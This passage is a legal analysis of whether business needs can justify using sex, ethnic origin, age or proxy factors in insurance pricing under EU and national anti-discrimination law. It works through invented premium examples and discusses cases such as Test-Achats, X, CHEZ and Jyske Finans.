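# Can a business need justify using protected characteristics in automated insurance pricing? EU and national anti-discrimination law

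## How insurers set prices and which anti-discrimination rules apply

Insurers base each customer's price at least partly on the claims they expect from that customer. They cannot know in advance who will crash a car or fall ill, so they group people with similar claims records and charge each group a different price. Some traits that predict claims are also protected characteristics, which are personal traits, such as sex, ethnic origin, age or disability, on which a law forbids discrimination. For example, young drivers cause more accidents on average than middle-aged ones, and a person with a serious illness is likely to cost a life insurer more.

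To resolve this conflict, European Union law and the laws of the member states let an insurer defend a price difference with a business reason for some traits but not for others. Whether the defence works also depends on which part of the price the difference arises in, because a reason that explains one part may be irrelevant to another.

### What a premium contains

The core of a premium is the risk premium, which covers the customer's expected claims. The insurer adds a profit margin and its expenses, including the cost of selling and administering the policy and any commission to an intermediary. Many insurers also make a commercial adjustment, such as a welcome discount or a limit on how fast the price may rise at renewal. Adjusting a price to what the customer is likely to accept is called price optimisation.

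An invented motor policy for a 23-year-old driver shows how the parts of a price combine. The insurer expects claims of €570 a year and expenses of €130, so it needs €700 to break even. A margin of 5 percent brings the price to €735. A welcome discount of €50 cuts that to €685, so the insurer expects to lose money in the first year.

The Dutch financial markets supervisor, the AFM, used this distinction to look for price differences that risk does not explain. *Een eerlijke premie voor loyale verzekerden* (2025), its study of loyal customers' premiums, draws on three years of data on 47.7 million policies from 18 insurers with 31 brands. The AFM divided the premium each customer paid by the "technical premium", the insurer's own estimate of claims and expenses. In the invented example, a customer who pays €735 on a technical premium of €700 has a ratio of 1.05. A customer who has been with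 the insurer for ten years and pays €784 on the same technical premium has a ratio of 1.12.

In 2023, almost half the brands had at least one product on which the ratio was at least 5 percent higher for customers who had stayed more than nine years than for customers in their second year. For car insurance, the share of brands was between 19 and 30 percent, depending on the type of cover, and for liability insurance it was close to zero. The market average hardly showed the pattern because other brands earned less on their loyal customers. *EIOPA's Third IDD Report* (Lehtmets, 2026), a commentary on a European review of insurance distribution, reports that the German supervisor BaFin has also found premium differences that go beyond actuarial calculation.

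None of this proves that insurers intended to charge loyal customers more. In the follow-up interviews behind *Uitkomsten gesprekken margepersonalisatie* (2025), every insurer told the AFM that it did not set premiums based on how long a customer had been with it. At some insurers, welcome discounts continued past the first year, usually because of technical faults. Others capped yearly price changes, so some customers' premiums lagged behind the cost of insuring them. One insurer deliberately lowered premiums for young drivers, who would otherwise have faced very high prices.

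These adjustments matter for discrimination law because claims data cannot explain them. Higher claims costs among older drivers may explain a higher risk premium, but not a higher margin on top of it. A loyalty surcharge can also affect older people more, even if the insurer does not use age to set it, because they switch insurers less often than younger people, according to consumer research by the AFM. The AFM treated this as a matter of product design and fair treatment of customers, and did not examine it as age discrimination.

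### From rating factors to a price

A rating factor is a piece of information about the customer or the insured object that changes the price. In a conventional motor tariff an actuary estimates the effect of each factor from past claims with a regression, usually a generalised linear model. The model adds up the effects on a logarithmic scale, so on the scale of euros they multiply:

risk premium = base price × age factor × car factor × district factor × parking factor

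Suppose the base price is €250, the expected claims of a 50-year-old with a modest car in a quiet district. The factors are 1.60 for a driver aged 23, 1.25 for a powerful engine, 1.20 for a busy city district and 0.95 for a private garage. Multiplying the base price by these factors gives the €570 in the example above. The effect of each factor is easy to see. A powerful engine adds 25 percent for every driver, and the insurer can show that it charges a 23-year-old 60 percent more than a 50-year-old with the same car, district and parking.

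A machine-learned model calculates prices differently. Gradient boosting, a common type, builds hundreds of small decision trees in sequence. Each tree splits past policies with a few yes-or-no questions (is the driver under 26, is the engine above a certain power) and corrects some of the error left by the earlier trees. The price combines the results of all the trees, so the effect of one factor can depend on the others, and the model contains no single figure for the effect of being young. The powerful engine might add 40 percent for the 23-year-old but only 10 percent for a 50-year-old. With the other figures unchanged, the younger driver's risk premium rises from €570 to about €638, while the premium for a 50-year-old with the same car, district and garage falls from about €356 to €314.

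Traditional and machine-learned pricing models differ in degree. An actuary can write an interaction between age and engine power into a regression by hand, while a machine-learned model can include a great many such interactions without anyone specifying them. In his dissertation on insurance discrimination, *Where Law meets Artificial Intelligence* (2026), van Bekkum warns that insurers may struggle to understand the statistical relationships behind such a model's output. Insurers can also combine the two. EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025), the EU insurance authority's guidance to national supervisors, lists using complex models only to challenge and fine-tune traditional ones as one way to make prices explainable. The final tariff then remains a readable set of multipliers, although some of them may be based on a machine-learned model's output.

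Fine-grained prices do not require the newest methods. Van Bekkum recounts that the Dutch consumer organisation Consumentenbond found in 2015 that car insurance premiums could differ between numbers 11A and 11B on the same street. In 2022 it still found differences of up to €200 a year between next-door neighbours of the same age and gender with the same car.

Insurers' main argument for separating customers by risk is adverse selection, in which low-risk customers leave because they pay the same price as high-risk ones. If an insurer has 1,000 drivers who each cost it €300 a year and 1,000 who each cost it €600, a single price of €450 covers its costs. But if a rival offers the first group €350 and they leave, the insurer loses €150 on each remaining customer. In an answer to parliament published in the Officiële Bekendmakingen (the state's official publications), the Dutch government said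 that pooling high and low risks keeps premiums lower and more stable, but that an insurer can gain by seeking out safer customers, because its lower costs let it charge less.

The strength of the adverse selection argument depends on whether low-risk customers can drop their cover or switch to a cheaper insurer. Drivers cannot simply drop liability cover that the law requires. And if the law forbids every insurer to use a factor, no competitor can openly use it to offer a lower price. Adverse selection is therefore a stronger argument against one insurer giving up a factor alone than against a market-wide ban.

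### How far machine learning has reached pricing

Most published figures on AI in European insurance don't separate pricing from other uses. EIOPA's *From "Traditional AI" to "Generative AI"* (2025) reports that 50 percent of insurers use AI in non-life insurance, which includes motor and home cover, and 24 percent in life insurance. Most of these systems used supervised machine learning, where a model learns from past cases with known outcomes. The percentages, taken from EIOPA's 2024 report on digitalisation, cover fraud detection and claims handling as well as pricing, so they overstate the share of insurers whose prices come from a machine-learned model.

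Van Bekkum concludes that most European insurers seem hesitant to use machine learning for risk assessment, though some have embraced it, in a few cases for fully automatic decisions. He relies partly on a June 2023 EIOPA survey, in which insurers that used AI mostly chose simpler, explainable methods such as advanced regressions and models built from decision trees.

Newer surveys show fast growth, but mainly in other tasks. Nearly two-thirds of the 347 insurers that answered a survey by EIOPA (2026) were using generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and text generators. Most were still testing it, and 64 percent of the uses were back-office tools, such as those that extract data from invoices or assist underwriters. Lehtmets reports that adoption in insurance sales remains uneven across countries and that many insurers are still running pilots.

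Machine-learned pricing is established in Europe but probably not yet the norm. The best evidence on which methods insurers use is more than three years old, so machine learning may well be more common now. Discrimination law applies whether or not an insurer uses it, because the rules concern the difference in treatment.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

The EU equality directives, which member states must turn into national rules, define discrimination in almost the same way. The definition most relevant to insurance is in Article 2 of *Council Directive 2004/113/EC* (2004), on equal treatment of men and women in goods and services. Under that article, an insurer discriminates directly when it treats a person less favourably, on grounds of sex, than it treats, has treated or would treat another person in a comparable situation.

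Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule or practice that looks neutral would cause a particular disadvantage to either women or men, unless it has an objective justification. Such a practice is justified, and therefore lawful, if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

The definition of direct discrimination contains no such exception. An insurer that multiplies a premium by 1.60 because the driver is 23 uses age directly. If it multiplies the premium by 1.20 because of the district, it uses a neutral factor, which becomes a legal problem if it disadvantages a protected group more than others. Engine power is another neutral factor. Men drive more powerful cars on average, but EIOPA notes that the European Commission considers that insurers should remain free to price by engine size.

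EU law also has a specific insurance rule on sex. For new contracts, Article 5 of Directive 2004/113 prohibits differences in individuals' premiums or benefits that result from using sex in the calculation or from the costs of pregnancy and maternity. The article originally let member states permit proportionate differences based on sex if accurate actuarial data supported them, but the Court of Justice annulled that option in *Test-Achats* (2011).

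### Which characteristics the rules cover

The directives do not protect every characteristic in every market. The table shows their reach for insurance that consumers buy for themselves.

| Characteristic | EU directive | Does it cover consumer insurance? | What governs the premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic origin | 2000/43 | Yes | The directive as a minimum, and national law |
| Sex, including pregnancy and maternity | 2004/113 | Yes, if the insurance is private, voluntary and separate from employment | The directive as a minimum, with its own rule on premiums, and national law |
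| Age and disability | 2000/78 | No, only employment and occupation | National law, in some countries with an actuarial exception |
| Religion or belief, and sexual orientation | 2000/78 | No, only employment and occupation | National law |
| Nationality | None of these three | Only through separate rules | EU Treaty and sector rules, and national law |

An actuarial exception is a statutory rule that lets insurers openly use a protected characteristic if risk data support it. These exceptions matter most for age and disability because no EU directive regulates the use of those traits in consumer insurance. In 2008 the Commission proposed a directive to extend protection on these grounds to goods and services. It required the agreement of every member state, and they had still not agreed more than fifteen years later.

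Whether EU or national law governs the use of age and disability in insurance can depend on whether the cover comes through a job. If an employer provides disability cover as part of an employee's pay, the EU employment directive applies to both characteristics. If the same person buys similar cover privately, national law governs their use.

Directive 2000/43 expressly excludes differences of treatment based on nationality. But Article 18 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids nationality discrimination within the scope of the EU treaties, and chiefly protects citizens of one member state in another. Since a 2021 reform, motor insurers that take a customer's claims history into account may not add a surcharge because of the customer's nationality, or solely because the customer used to live in another member state.

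Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on any ground, including sex, ethnic origin, genetic features, language, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. But the Charter binds member states only when they implement EU law, and it does not extend EU law to new areas. A 70-year-old who pays more for travel insurance therefore probably cannot rely on Article 21 alone, since no directive regulates age discrimination in that market.

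Where EU law does apply, the Court of Justice can review whether EU legislation complies with the article, as it did in *Test-Achats*. Since the 2018 *Egenberger* judgment, which concerned religion in employment, it has also been clear that a person can invoke the article against a private party, even where a national statute conflicts with it.

### Where a business need enters

"Fundamental business need" describes in ordinary words what an insurer argues when it defends a price difference. The directives do not use this phrase. The legal term is "legitimate aim", and the Court of Justice has also required the undertaking to have a real need. Whether such a need can help an insurer depends on which characteristic is at issue, whether the insurer uses it directly or indirectly, and which country's law applies.

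An insurer that meets the minimum requirements of an EU anti-discrimination directive can still break a stricter national law. Article 7 of Directive 2004/113 allows member states to protect people more strongly than the directive requires, and Directive 2000/43 has a similar provision.

Different rules apply to the factors in the 23-year-old's price. The age factor of 1.60 uses age directly, which EU law does not regulate in consumer insurance, so whether the insurer may use it depends on the law of the country where it sells the policy. If the district factor of 1.20 puts residents of a particular ethnic origin at a disadvantage, the insurer needs an objective justification in every member state, and accurate claims data for the district would be a natural starting point. Equally accurate data could not justify a factor for being male in any member state.

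## Sex and ethnic origin: why no business need permits direct use

EU law does not let an insurer charge a consumer more under a new contract because of their sex or ethnic origin, however good its claims data. EU legislation never contained an exception for insurers that covered ethnic origin. It had one for sex until the Court of Justice removed it in *Test-Achats*, the leading case on whether accurate statistics can justify a different price.

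### The three paragraphs of Article 5

Article 5(1) of Council Directive 2004/113/EC, known as the unisex rule, bans sex-based differences in individuals' premiums and benefits. The ban applies to the result, so insurers may still study how the costs of men and women differ.

Suppose a motor insurer expects claims of €600 a year from a man and €450 from a woman who are alike in every other rating factor. If 60 percent of these customers are men, the average is €540, and under the unisex rule everyone pays that risk premium. Each man then pays €60 less than his expected claims, and each woman pays €90 more than hers. If the share of men rose to 70 percent, the premium would rise to €555. The mix of men and women therefore still affects the price, but a man and a woman who are otherwise alike pay the same.

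The second paragraph contained the opt-out that the Court later annulled. Member states could use it only if they decided to do so before 21 December 2007 and accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. They had to inform the Commission, make sure the data were published and kept up to date, and review the decision after five years. A state whose law already required unisex prices could not drop that requirement.

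The third paragraph extends the ban to the costs of pregnancy and maternity. States could delay this rule until the end of 2009 but could not opt out of it. The legislature spread these costs across both sexes even though only women incur them, so even an undisputed difference in cost did not entitle an insurer to charge women more.

The European Commission (2011) reported in its *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC* that every member state had used the opt-out to allow sex-based prices for life insurance. For motor insurance, sixteen states allowed them, eight did not, and three supplied no information.

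### The Belgian challenge

Belgium used the opt-out only for life insurance. In June 2008 the consumer organisation Test-Achats and two men asked the Belgian Constitutional Court to annul the law. The men objected to paying more for life insurance than women of the same age and health. Article 5(2) permitted the Belgian law, so their complaint was in effect about the directive. Only the Court of Justice can declare an EU directive invalid, so in June 2009 the Belgian court asked it whether Article 5(2) was compatible with the fundamental right to equal treatment.

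Every government and EU institution that took part in the case defended the opt-out. The Commission did so even though, in its original proposal for the directive, it had included no such exception and had called sex-based premiums incompatible with equal treatment.

### Kokott: sex as a convenient substitute

Before the Court rules in an important case, one of its Advocates General gives an independent opinion, which the judges need not follow. *Opinion of Advocate General Kokott* (2010) accepted much of the insurers' case, including that an insurer may in principle assess groups instead of individuals. But the law determines which groups it may form. A health insurer could not vary its premiums by skin colour, for example, even if the risk of skin cancer varied with skin colour. Kokott saw no reason to protect people less against sex discrimination, because sex, like ethnic origin, is inseparable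 from the person and beyond their control. Age differs because everyone passes through different ages.

Kokott then distinguished biological differences, such as the fact that only women can become pregnant, from statistical ones. Men cause more serious accidents on average and die younger, but these averages also reflect people's work, family circumstances, diet, drinking, smoking and sport. As traditional roles weaken, sex becomes a poorer guide to such habits. Apart from measures that help a disadvantaged group, she considered direct discrimination permissible only if it is certain that relevant differences between men and women make it necessary, and averages cannot provide that certainty.

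The business case for using sex is that it is easy to record and check, while habits and living conditions are harder to measure and change over time. Kokott replied that practical difficulties do not justify using sex "for reasons of convenience", or as a "substitute criterion" for other features. She also rejected the argument that unisex prices would make some or all customers pay more, because purely financial considerations cannot justify direct sex discrimination and an increase for one sex would normally come with a reduction for the other. No party had argued that unisex prices would seriously endanger the finances of private insurance.

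If the judges had adopted this opinion in full, it would be fairly clear in law that neither the cost of collecting better data nor the accuracy of sex statistics can justify using sex in insurance pricing.

### The Court's narrower argument

In *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union agreed that Article 5(2) was invalid, but for a different reason. The Court reasoned that the legislature may choose when to act against discrimination, but once it acts, its measures must contribute coherently to their objective. It may still allow transitional periods and "derogations of limited scope". Because sex-based pricing was widespread in 2004, the legislature could phase it out. But Article 5(2) set no end date for the opt-outs, which states had to review after five years but did not have to end.

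The Council argued that men and women can present different insurance risks, so charging them different prices might not be unequal treatment. The Court answered that whether two situations are comparable depends on the purpose of the legislation. Article 5(1) was meant to introduce unisex premiums, and the directive's preamble presents them as a way to ensure equal treatment and describes the opt-outs as "exemptions". The directive was therefore based on the assumption that men and women were comparable as insurance customers. The Court held that an exemption that could last indefinitely worked against the aim of equal treatment and breached Article 21 of the Charter and Article 23, which requires equality between men and women. It declared Article 5(2) invalid from 21 December 2012.

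### Can accurate sex statistics ever justify a difference?

The Court made no finding on the quality of mortality or accident data, and did not adopt Kokott's argument about convenience. Insurance Europe's *Reaction to European gender ruling*, a statement by the European insurers' federation, therefore attributes the outcome to how the directive was constructed and notes that the judges did not address how private insurance works. Temming's *Case Note* (2012) reads the judgment more broadly, as meaning that sex-specific premiums are direct discrimination, which cannot be justified.

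The narrow reading fits the text better. If sex statistics could never justify a difference, the missing end date would hardly have mattered. The Court also expressly said that the legislature may allow limited derogations. But the narrow reading doesn't help insurers, because without Article 5(2) the unisex rule applies to every new contract within the directive's scope, with no defence of objective justification.

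The distinction does matter to legislators. Kokott accepted that the Council could in principle have left insurance out of the directive altogether. A separate directive on equal treatment in employment, 2006/54, still allows occupational pension schemes to set different benefits for men and women if actuarial factors justify them. The European Commission considers that *Test-Achats* has no legal implications for this provision, because Directive 2006/54 does not treat such differences as discriminatory. So a worker who converts a lump sum into an annuity by contracting directly with an insurer gets a unisex rate, while a scheme that pays its members an annuity may be able to use separate rates for men and women. The gap in life expectancy between men and women is the same in both cases, and the treatment differs because the legislature wrote the two rules differently.

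### A second test: life expectancy in *X*

Three years later the Court considered sex-based life expectancy under a directive that had never contained an actuarial opt-out. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Arrêt de la Cour (deuxième chambre)* (2014), the judgment in case C-318/13 *X*, concerned a Finnish man who had an accident at work in 1991. Finnish law entitled him to compensation for permanent harm. For less serious injuries the insurer paid a lump sum, which was meant to equal the value of a lifetime pension.

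The ministry's formula for that value used different death rates for men and women:

- men: 0.0000797 × e^(0.0875 × (age + 3))
- women: 0.0000168 × e^(0.1000 × (age + 3))

At age 50 this gives a yearly death rate of about 0.8 percent for a man and 0.3 percent for a woman. The formula therefore counted fewer years of pension for a man, which made his lump sum smaller. X received €4,197.98, and a woman of the same age in a comparable situation would have received €278.89 (about 7 percent) more.

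Finland argued that the formula treated the sexes equally. Women live longer on average, it said, so they need a larger lump sum to compensate them for the same injury over the rest of their lives, and a common death rate would put them at a disadvantage. The Court replied that this argument could at most justify the unequal treatment, not disprove it, as Finland had conceded at the hearing. It found no justification, because Directive 79/7, on equal treatment in statutory social security, lists its exceptions exhaustively and life expectancy is not among them.

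The Court also rejected the statistical method itself, though it could have decided the case without doing so. It held that the calculation could not rest on a generalisation about the average life expectancy of men and women, because it is not certain that a woman will always have a longer life expectancy than a man of the same age in a comparable situation. This is close to the test of certainty that Kokott, the Advocate General in both cases, had proposed in *Test-Achats*.

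Taken literally, the Court's reason would rule out nearly all insurance pricing, because it is also not certain that every smoker will die before every non-smoker. The argument makes sense only as a rule about protected characteristics, under which an insurer may use most group averages to set an individual's price, but not the average for his or her sex.

*X* therefore supports the broad reading of *Test-Achats*, although it concerned a statutory scheme and a directive with no exception for actuarial data. It does not settle whether the exception for occupational pensions is valid. Although the case came from Finland, the Danish employment ministry told parliament in a preliminary briefing that the judgment also affected Denmark's workers' compensation system (Beskæftigelsesministeriet, 2015).

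### Criticism and replies

Much of the criticism of *Test-Achats* concerns what the Court left out. Schanze, in *Injustice by Generalization* (2013), argues that the judges deleted the exception without asking whether the general rule made sense. The title uses a term from the German legal scholar Gabriele Britz. Any statistical category is unfair to the person who does not fit it, such as a cautious young man who pays for the accidents of reckless ones. A unisex price also generalises, and in the motor example above it charges each woman €90 more than women cost on average. Schanze thinks that whether a distinction is discriminatory depends on its history and social context, and that the Court should have examined both more closely because two men brought the claim.

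Schanze also faults the Court for ignoring the consequences. In January 2013, weeks after the change took effect, a German newspaper reported on a study of the new tariffs, which found that the sex that had previously paid more saved little, while premiums for the other sex sometimes rose sharply. These figures are early, and some of the other research Schanze uses was done for the insurance industry, though he considers it sound. Using an academic model, Sass and Seifried also found that compulsory unisex tariffs may cause significant welfare losses.

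Lima Rego (2014), in *Statistics as a basis for discrimination in the insurance business*, accepts that average premiums may have risen and considers this reasonable for the sake of equality. That position is defensible in a dispute about a fundamental right, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks sex-based pricing wrongs nobody. Schanze cites a University of St. Gallen survey of consumers in five countries that partly supports both sides. Respondents accepted sex as a pricing criterion, most readily in motor insurance, but they accepted sex and age less than any other criteria.

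A different objection is that charging equal prices for unequal risks is itself unequal treatment. *Equal Treatment through Discrimination* (2014), a paper from the think tank Centre for European Policy (cep), argues that this breaches the Charter and gives men's risk of prostate cancer as an example. The example is a poor one because women do not have a prostate, so sex determines whether any individual can have the risk at all. The Commission allows insurers to offer separate cover for such conditions. The dispute is about traits such as longevity and accident risk, where the sexes differ on average but overlap a great deal.

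Actuarial Post's *The X factor, or why women live longer than men* also criticises Kokott's account of longevity. It argues that people have known since 1750 that males die earlier, and that this holds at all ages, in all countries and in other species. It concedes that the gap had narrowed from over four years to under three, which suggests that social conditions explain part of it. Lima Rego cites a medical review that found no clear evidence of a biological cause and suggested that biology could account for only a small part of the gap. If biology explains a substantial part, sex is more than a proxy for habits, and Kokott's argument about convenience is weaker for life insurance. The argument would still apply to motor insurance, where a driver's sex does not indicate that driver's skill or mileage.

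Lima Rego agrees with the result but says that the Court went "too far by saying too little". She proposes that an insurer should have to pass two tests before using a protected characteristic:

1. There is evidence that the statistical pattern has an explanation unrelated to past discrimination.
2. No other known factor predicts the outcome better, and none predicts it equally well or slightly less well while burdening people's rights less.

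She expects the link between sex and serious accidents to fail the first test, because for decades men did most of the driving. She is less sure about longevity. She thinks sex fails the second test because insurers could use more relevant factors, such as smoking, nutrition and occupation, even if that information costs more. The legal scholar Norbert Reich accepts that sex-based motor and health premiums might have failed a strict proportionality test, but he would have kept sex-based pricing for life insurance.

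These proposals would have given insurers the guidance on other characteristics that the Court did not provide. They would also have opened the data for every product to dispute. The unisex rule avoids such disputes but treats strong and weak correlations alike.

### What insurers may still do with data on sex

Article 5(1) prohibits only sex-based differences in individuals' premiums and benefits, so an insurer may still collect and store data on sex. The Commission's guidelines list several lawful uses of this data.

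| Use | What the insurer may do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reserving and internal pricing | Calculate the funds it must hold for future claims, and monitor the mix of men and women it insures | No difference in individual premiums or benefits |
| Reinsurance | Take sex into account when it agrees a price with the reinsurer that takes over part of its risk | No difference in individual premiums or benefits |
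| Marketing | Aim advertising at men or at women | It generally may not refuse a product because of the customer's sex |
| Medical underwriting | Ask different health questions, require different tests and apply different normal ranges | No questions about pregnancy |
| Cover for conditions of one sex | Offer cover for prostate or uterine cancer, for example | A legitimate aim and appropriate, necessary means; not for pregnancy or maternity |

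Internal monitoring and marketing can affect prices indirectly. If the motor insurer in the example attracts more women through advertising, so that men make up 40 percent of its customers, the common premium falls from €540 to €510 for both women and men.

Medical underwriting comes closest to using sex directly. A woman with a family history of breast cancer will generally pay a surcharge, while a man with the same history will not, because he is very unlikely to develop the disease. The Commission explains that the insurer is pricing the family history, which it cannot interpret without knowing the person's sex. This seems right for physiological differences, but the same reasoning could justify direct use of sex if an insurer applied it to behaviour, for instance by claiming that a powerful car indicates a different risk when a man drives it. The Commission's guidelines are its own interpretation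 and do not bind the Court.

Some older sex-based prices also remain lawful. The unisex rule covers new contracts, including those where the insurer made the offer before 21 December 2012 but the customer accepted it on or after that date. An agreement to extend an expiring contract also counts as new. But the Commission does not regard an old contract as new if it renews automatically because nobody cancels it. Kokott had proposed applying the rule to existing contracts after a transitional period, because a life policy can run for decades.

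### Ethnic origin: no exception to begin with

The lawyer Philippa Watson, in a comment on *Test-Achats* quoted by Lima Rego, asked why premiums should not reflect a proven difference in risk between people of different ethnic origin. The legal reason is that Directive 2000/43 prohibits direct discrimination on this ground and, as Kokott pointed out, contains no exemption for actuarial factors. It never had a counterpart to Article 5(2), so member states could not authorise insurers to use ethnic origin even temporarily.

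Suppose an insurer's records show that drivers of one ethnic origin cost it 15 percent more in claims, even after accounting for age, car and district. If the insurer raises their premiums by 15 percent, it treats them less favourably because of their ethnic origin, and more precise data would not make the surcharge lawful.

The insurer might argue, as the Council did in *Test-Achats*, that customers with different expected claims are not in a comparable situation. This would probably fail. The Court judges comparability by the purpose of the legislation, and the directive against ethnic discrimination makes no allowance for actuarial data, so the Court has little reason to accept ethnic origin as a measure of risk. If anything, the argument is weaker for ethnic origin than for sex, where the legislature had recognised that risks might differ.

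An accurate correlation is also not enough to justify direct use. American life insurers charged black customers more than white ones until the 1960s because white Americans lived longer on average. The statistic was correct, but to the extent that discrimination caused the shorter lives, the higher premium added to the harm its victims had already suffered. Lima Rego compares this with *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984), in which a Florida court had transferred custody of a white child from her mother to her father after the mother married a black man. The US Supreme Court accepted that the child might suffer from other people's prejudice but held that this could not justify the transfer.

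If an insurer suspects that ethnic origin is only a proxy for another factor, such as annual mileage or traffic density, it must measure that factor directly. The rules on indirect discrimination then apply to the result.

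## When a neutral factor stands in for a protected characteristic

An insurer that may not price by sex or ethnic origin can still use many factors that correlate with them. Whether a business need can justify such a factor depends first on how a court classifies it. Claims data may help the insurer justify a factor that counts as neutral, but not one that counts as direct use of the protected characteristic. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, observe that this technical distinction determines how decision-makers, potential victims and society share the burdens of inequality.

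Using a factor that does not mention sex or ethnic origin can still count as direct use of the characteristic in two situations. The factor may be inseparable from the characteristic, as pregnancy is from sex, or the insurer may have chosen a less closely linked factor, such as a district, because of the ethnic origin of the people who live there. The table orders seven factors from the most to the least closely linked to a protected characteristic.

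| Factor | Link to the characteristic | Probable treatment in EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | Only women can be pregnant | Direct sex discrimination |
| First name | Usually reveals sex, and often suggests ethnic origin | Unsettled, but hard to explain except by the characteristic |
| Birthplace | One of several signs of ethnic origin | Not enough by itself to show ethnic discrimination |
| Nationality | Another sign of ethnic origin | Outside the directive on ethnic origin, but other rules may forbid it |
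| Postcode | Depends on who lives there | Usually neutral, so the insurer must justify any particular disadvantage |
| Occupation | Many occupations employ mostly men or mostly women | Usually neutral, with the same duty to justify |
| Engine size | Men drive more powerful cars on average | Permissible, because it measures risk itself |

### Criteria that are inseparable from a characteristic

The Court of Justice decided the standard case on pregnancy, *Dekker*, in 1990. A Dutch youth training centre refused to hire Elisabeth Dekker, whom its selection committee considered the best candidate, because she was pregnant. The centre's insurer would not reimburse her sickness benefits, and the centre said it could not afford a replacement while she was away. The Court held that the refusal was direct sex discrimination, because only women can be refused a job on the ground of pregnancy, and that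 the centre's financial loss could not justify it.

The Court applied similar reasoning to marriage in two disputes that arose before Germany and France let same-sex couples marry. In *Maruko* (2008), a German theatre pension scheme refused a survivor's pension to a man whose registered partner had died, because it paid these pensions only to spouses. The Court held that this was direct discrimination on grounds of sexual orientation if German law put registered partners in a comparable position to spouses for that pension. In *Hay* (2013), a French bank gave employees extra leave and a bonus when they married, but not when they entered a civil partnership. The Court found direct discrimination even though different-sex couples could also choose a civil partnership, because same-sex couples could not marry.

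Pregnancy and marital status do not match sex and sexual orientation exactly, because most women are not pregnant at any given time and many heterosexual employees never marry. But a rule against pregnant applicants can harm only women, and a benefit for married employees excluded every same-sex couple.

A strong statistical link between a neutral factor and a protected characteristic is not enough for direct discrimination. Weerts and colleagues give the example of *Kalliri*, where police applicants had to be at least 1.70 metres tall. The rule excluded a large majority of women, but some women met it and some men did not. The Court treated it as indirect discrimination, which the state could try to justify.

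A first name is tied to sex less closely than pregnancy but more closely than height. Pricing by first name would separate men from women almost as well as asking their sex, but some names belong to both, so a strict test of inseparability might not cover the practice. The insurer would still struggle to explain the factor, since a name does not cause accidents. A court could infer that the insurer used names because of the sex or ethnic origin they suggest, and that reason could make the practice direct discrimination.

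### *CHEZ*: the reason behind a district rule

The leading case on a company's reasons concerns the height of electricity meters. Anelia Nikolova ran a grocer's shop in Gizdova mahala, a mostly Roma district of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa. In 1999 and 2000, the electricity company CHEZ mounted every customer's meter in the district on pylons, six to seven metres above the ground. In other districts it placed meters at 1.70 metres, usually on the customer's property. CHEZ said it did this to stop tampering and illegal connections. Nikolova complained that she could not check her meter and that her bills were too high.

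In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union first had to decide whether Directive 2000/43 protected Nikolova even though she is not Roma. The Court held that it did, because the directive also covers people who suffer alongside the ethnic group that a measure affects. By the same reasoning, any resident who pays a discriminatory district surcharge could challenge it, whatever their ethnic origin.

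The Court held that the high meters were direct discrimination if CHEZ had introduced or kept them for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most residents. It did not matter that other people lived in the district too. The Bulgarian court had to establish the reason, and could take several facts into account:

- CHEZ used the high meters only in districts known to be mostly Roma.
- In other cases it had asserted that mainly Roma people damaged meters and made illegal connections, which could suggest prejudice.
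- It offered no evidence of the damage and called it "common knowledge".
- It imposed the measure on everyone in the district, whether or not they had tampered with a meter, and kept it for nearly 25 years.

If such facts create a presumption of discrimination, the company must prove that its reasons were unrelated to ethnic origin. An insurer could argue that it calculated its district factors from claims in the same way everywhere. That argument would fail if the insurer had singled out minority districts, or if it charged more in a minority district than in another district with the same claims record.

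Placing the meters high could be indirect discrimination even if the reason was not ethnic. The Court said a neutral criterion refers to factors "different from and not equivalent to the protected characteristic". The disadvantage does not have to be serious, as long as it falls particularly on people of a certain ethnic origin. So an insurer could not escape the rules merely because its district surcharge was small. The Dutch equality body has examined a life insurer's use of postcodes as possible indirect discrimination.

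### How strictly the Court read the justification

Because the case concerned ethnic origin, the Court held that judges must interpret objective justification strictly. It accepted that preventing fraud, protecting people from dangerous connections and securing the electricity supply were legitimate aims. But CHEZ had to prove that tampering had occurred and show how common it was. It also had to explain why a major risk remained about 25 years later.

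The high meters seemed capable of preventing tampering, but they would not be necessary if a less restrictive measure could solve the problem. The Bulgarian equality body told the Court that other electricity companies had returned their meters to a normal height and used other techniques instead.

Even if no alternative worked as well, the Bulgarian court had to weigh the harm to residents against the company's aims. The practice was stigmatising, it stopped people from monitoring their consumption, and it affected many residents who had done nothing wrong. The Court indicated that the harm appeared disproportionate and that the practice therefore could not be justified, but it left the final assessment to the Bulgarian court.

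Parts of this test should be easier for an insurer to meet. It normally has claims records for each district and can update them. A higher bill also stigmatises a neighbourhood less visibly than meters on pylons. But a careful driver in a district with many claims also pays for what other people do. The Court did not consider insurance, where customers share the cost of each other's losses by design, so it is unclear how strong this objection would be against a district factor.

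### Birthplace: *Jyske Finans* and the Danish housing cases

The Court took a much narrower view of birthplace two years later. Ismar Huskic was born in Bosnia and Herzegovina, had lived in Denmark since 1993 and had become a Danish citizen in 2000. He and his partner applied for a loan to buy a used car, and both sent copies of their Danish driving licences. The lender, Jyske Finans, also asked him for a passport or residence permit because his licence showed he was born outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association (EFTA). It did not ask his partner, who was born in Denmark, for either document.

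The Danish equality board awarded the claimant compensation for indirect discrimination, and a district court thought the discrimination was direct. In *Jyske Finans A/S v Ligebehandlingsnævnet* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union found neither. It reasoned that ethnic origin depends on several factors, including nationality, religion, language, culture and background. Country of birth is at most one of these factors, and no one can presume that each state has only one ethnic origin. The Court therefore found that a person's country of birth has no "direct or inextricable link" to ethnic origin by itself.

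The reasoning on indirect discrimination is less convincing. The lender's rule clearly spared most people of Danish origin, but the Court replied that the rule applied equally to everyone born outside the EU and EFTA. The Court required a disadvantage to people of a particular ethnic origin, and a specific rather than a general comparison. On this view, a rule that burdens many ethnic minorities at once can escape the directive more easily than a rule that burdens one.

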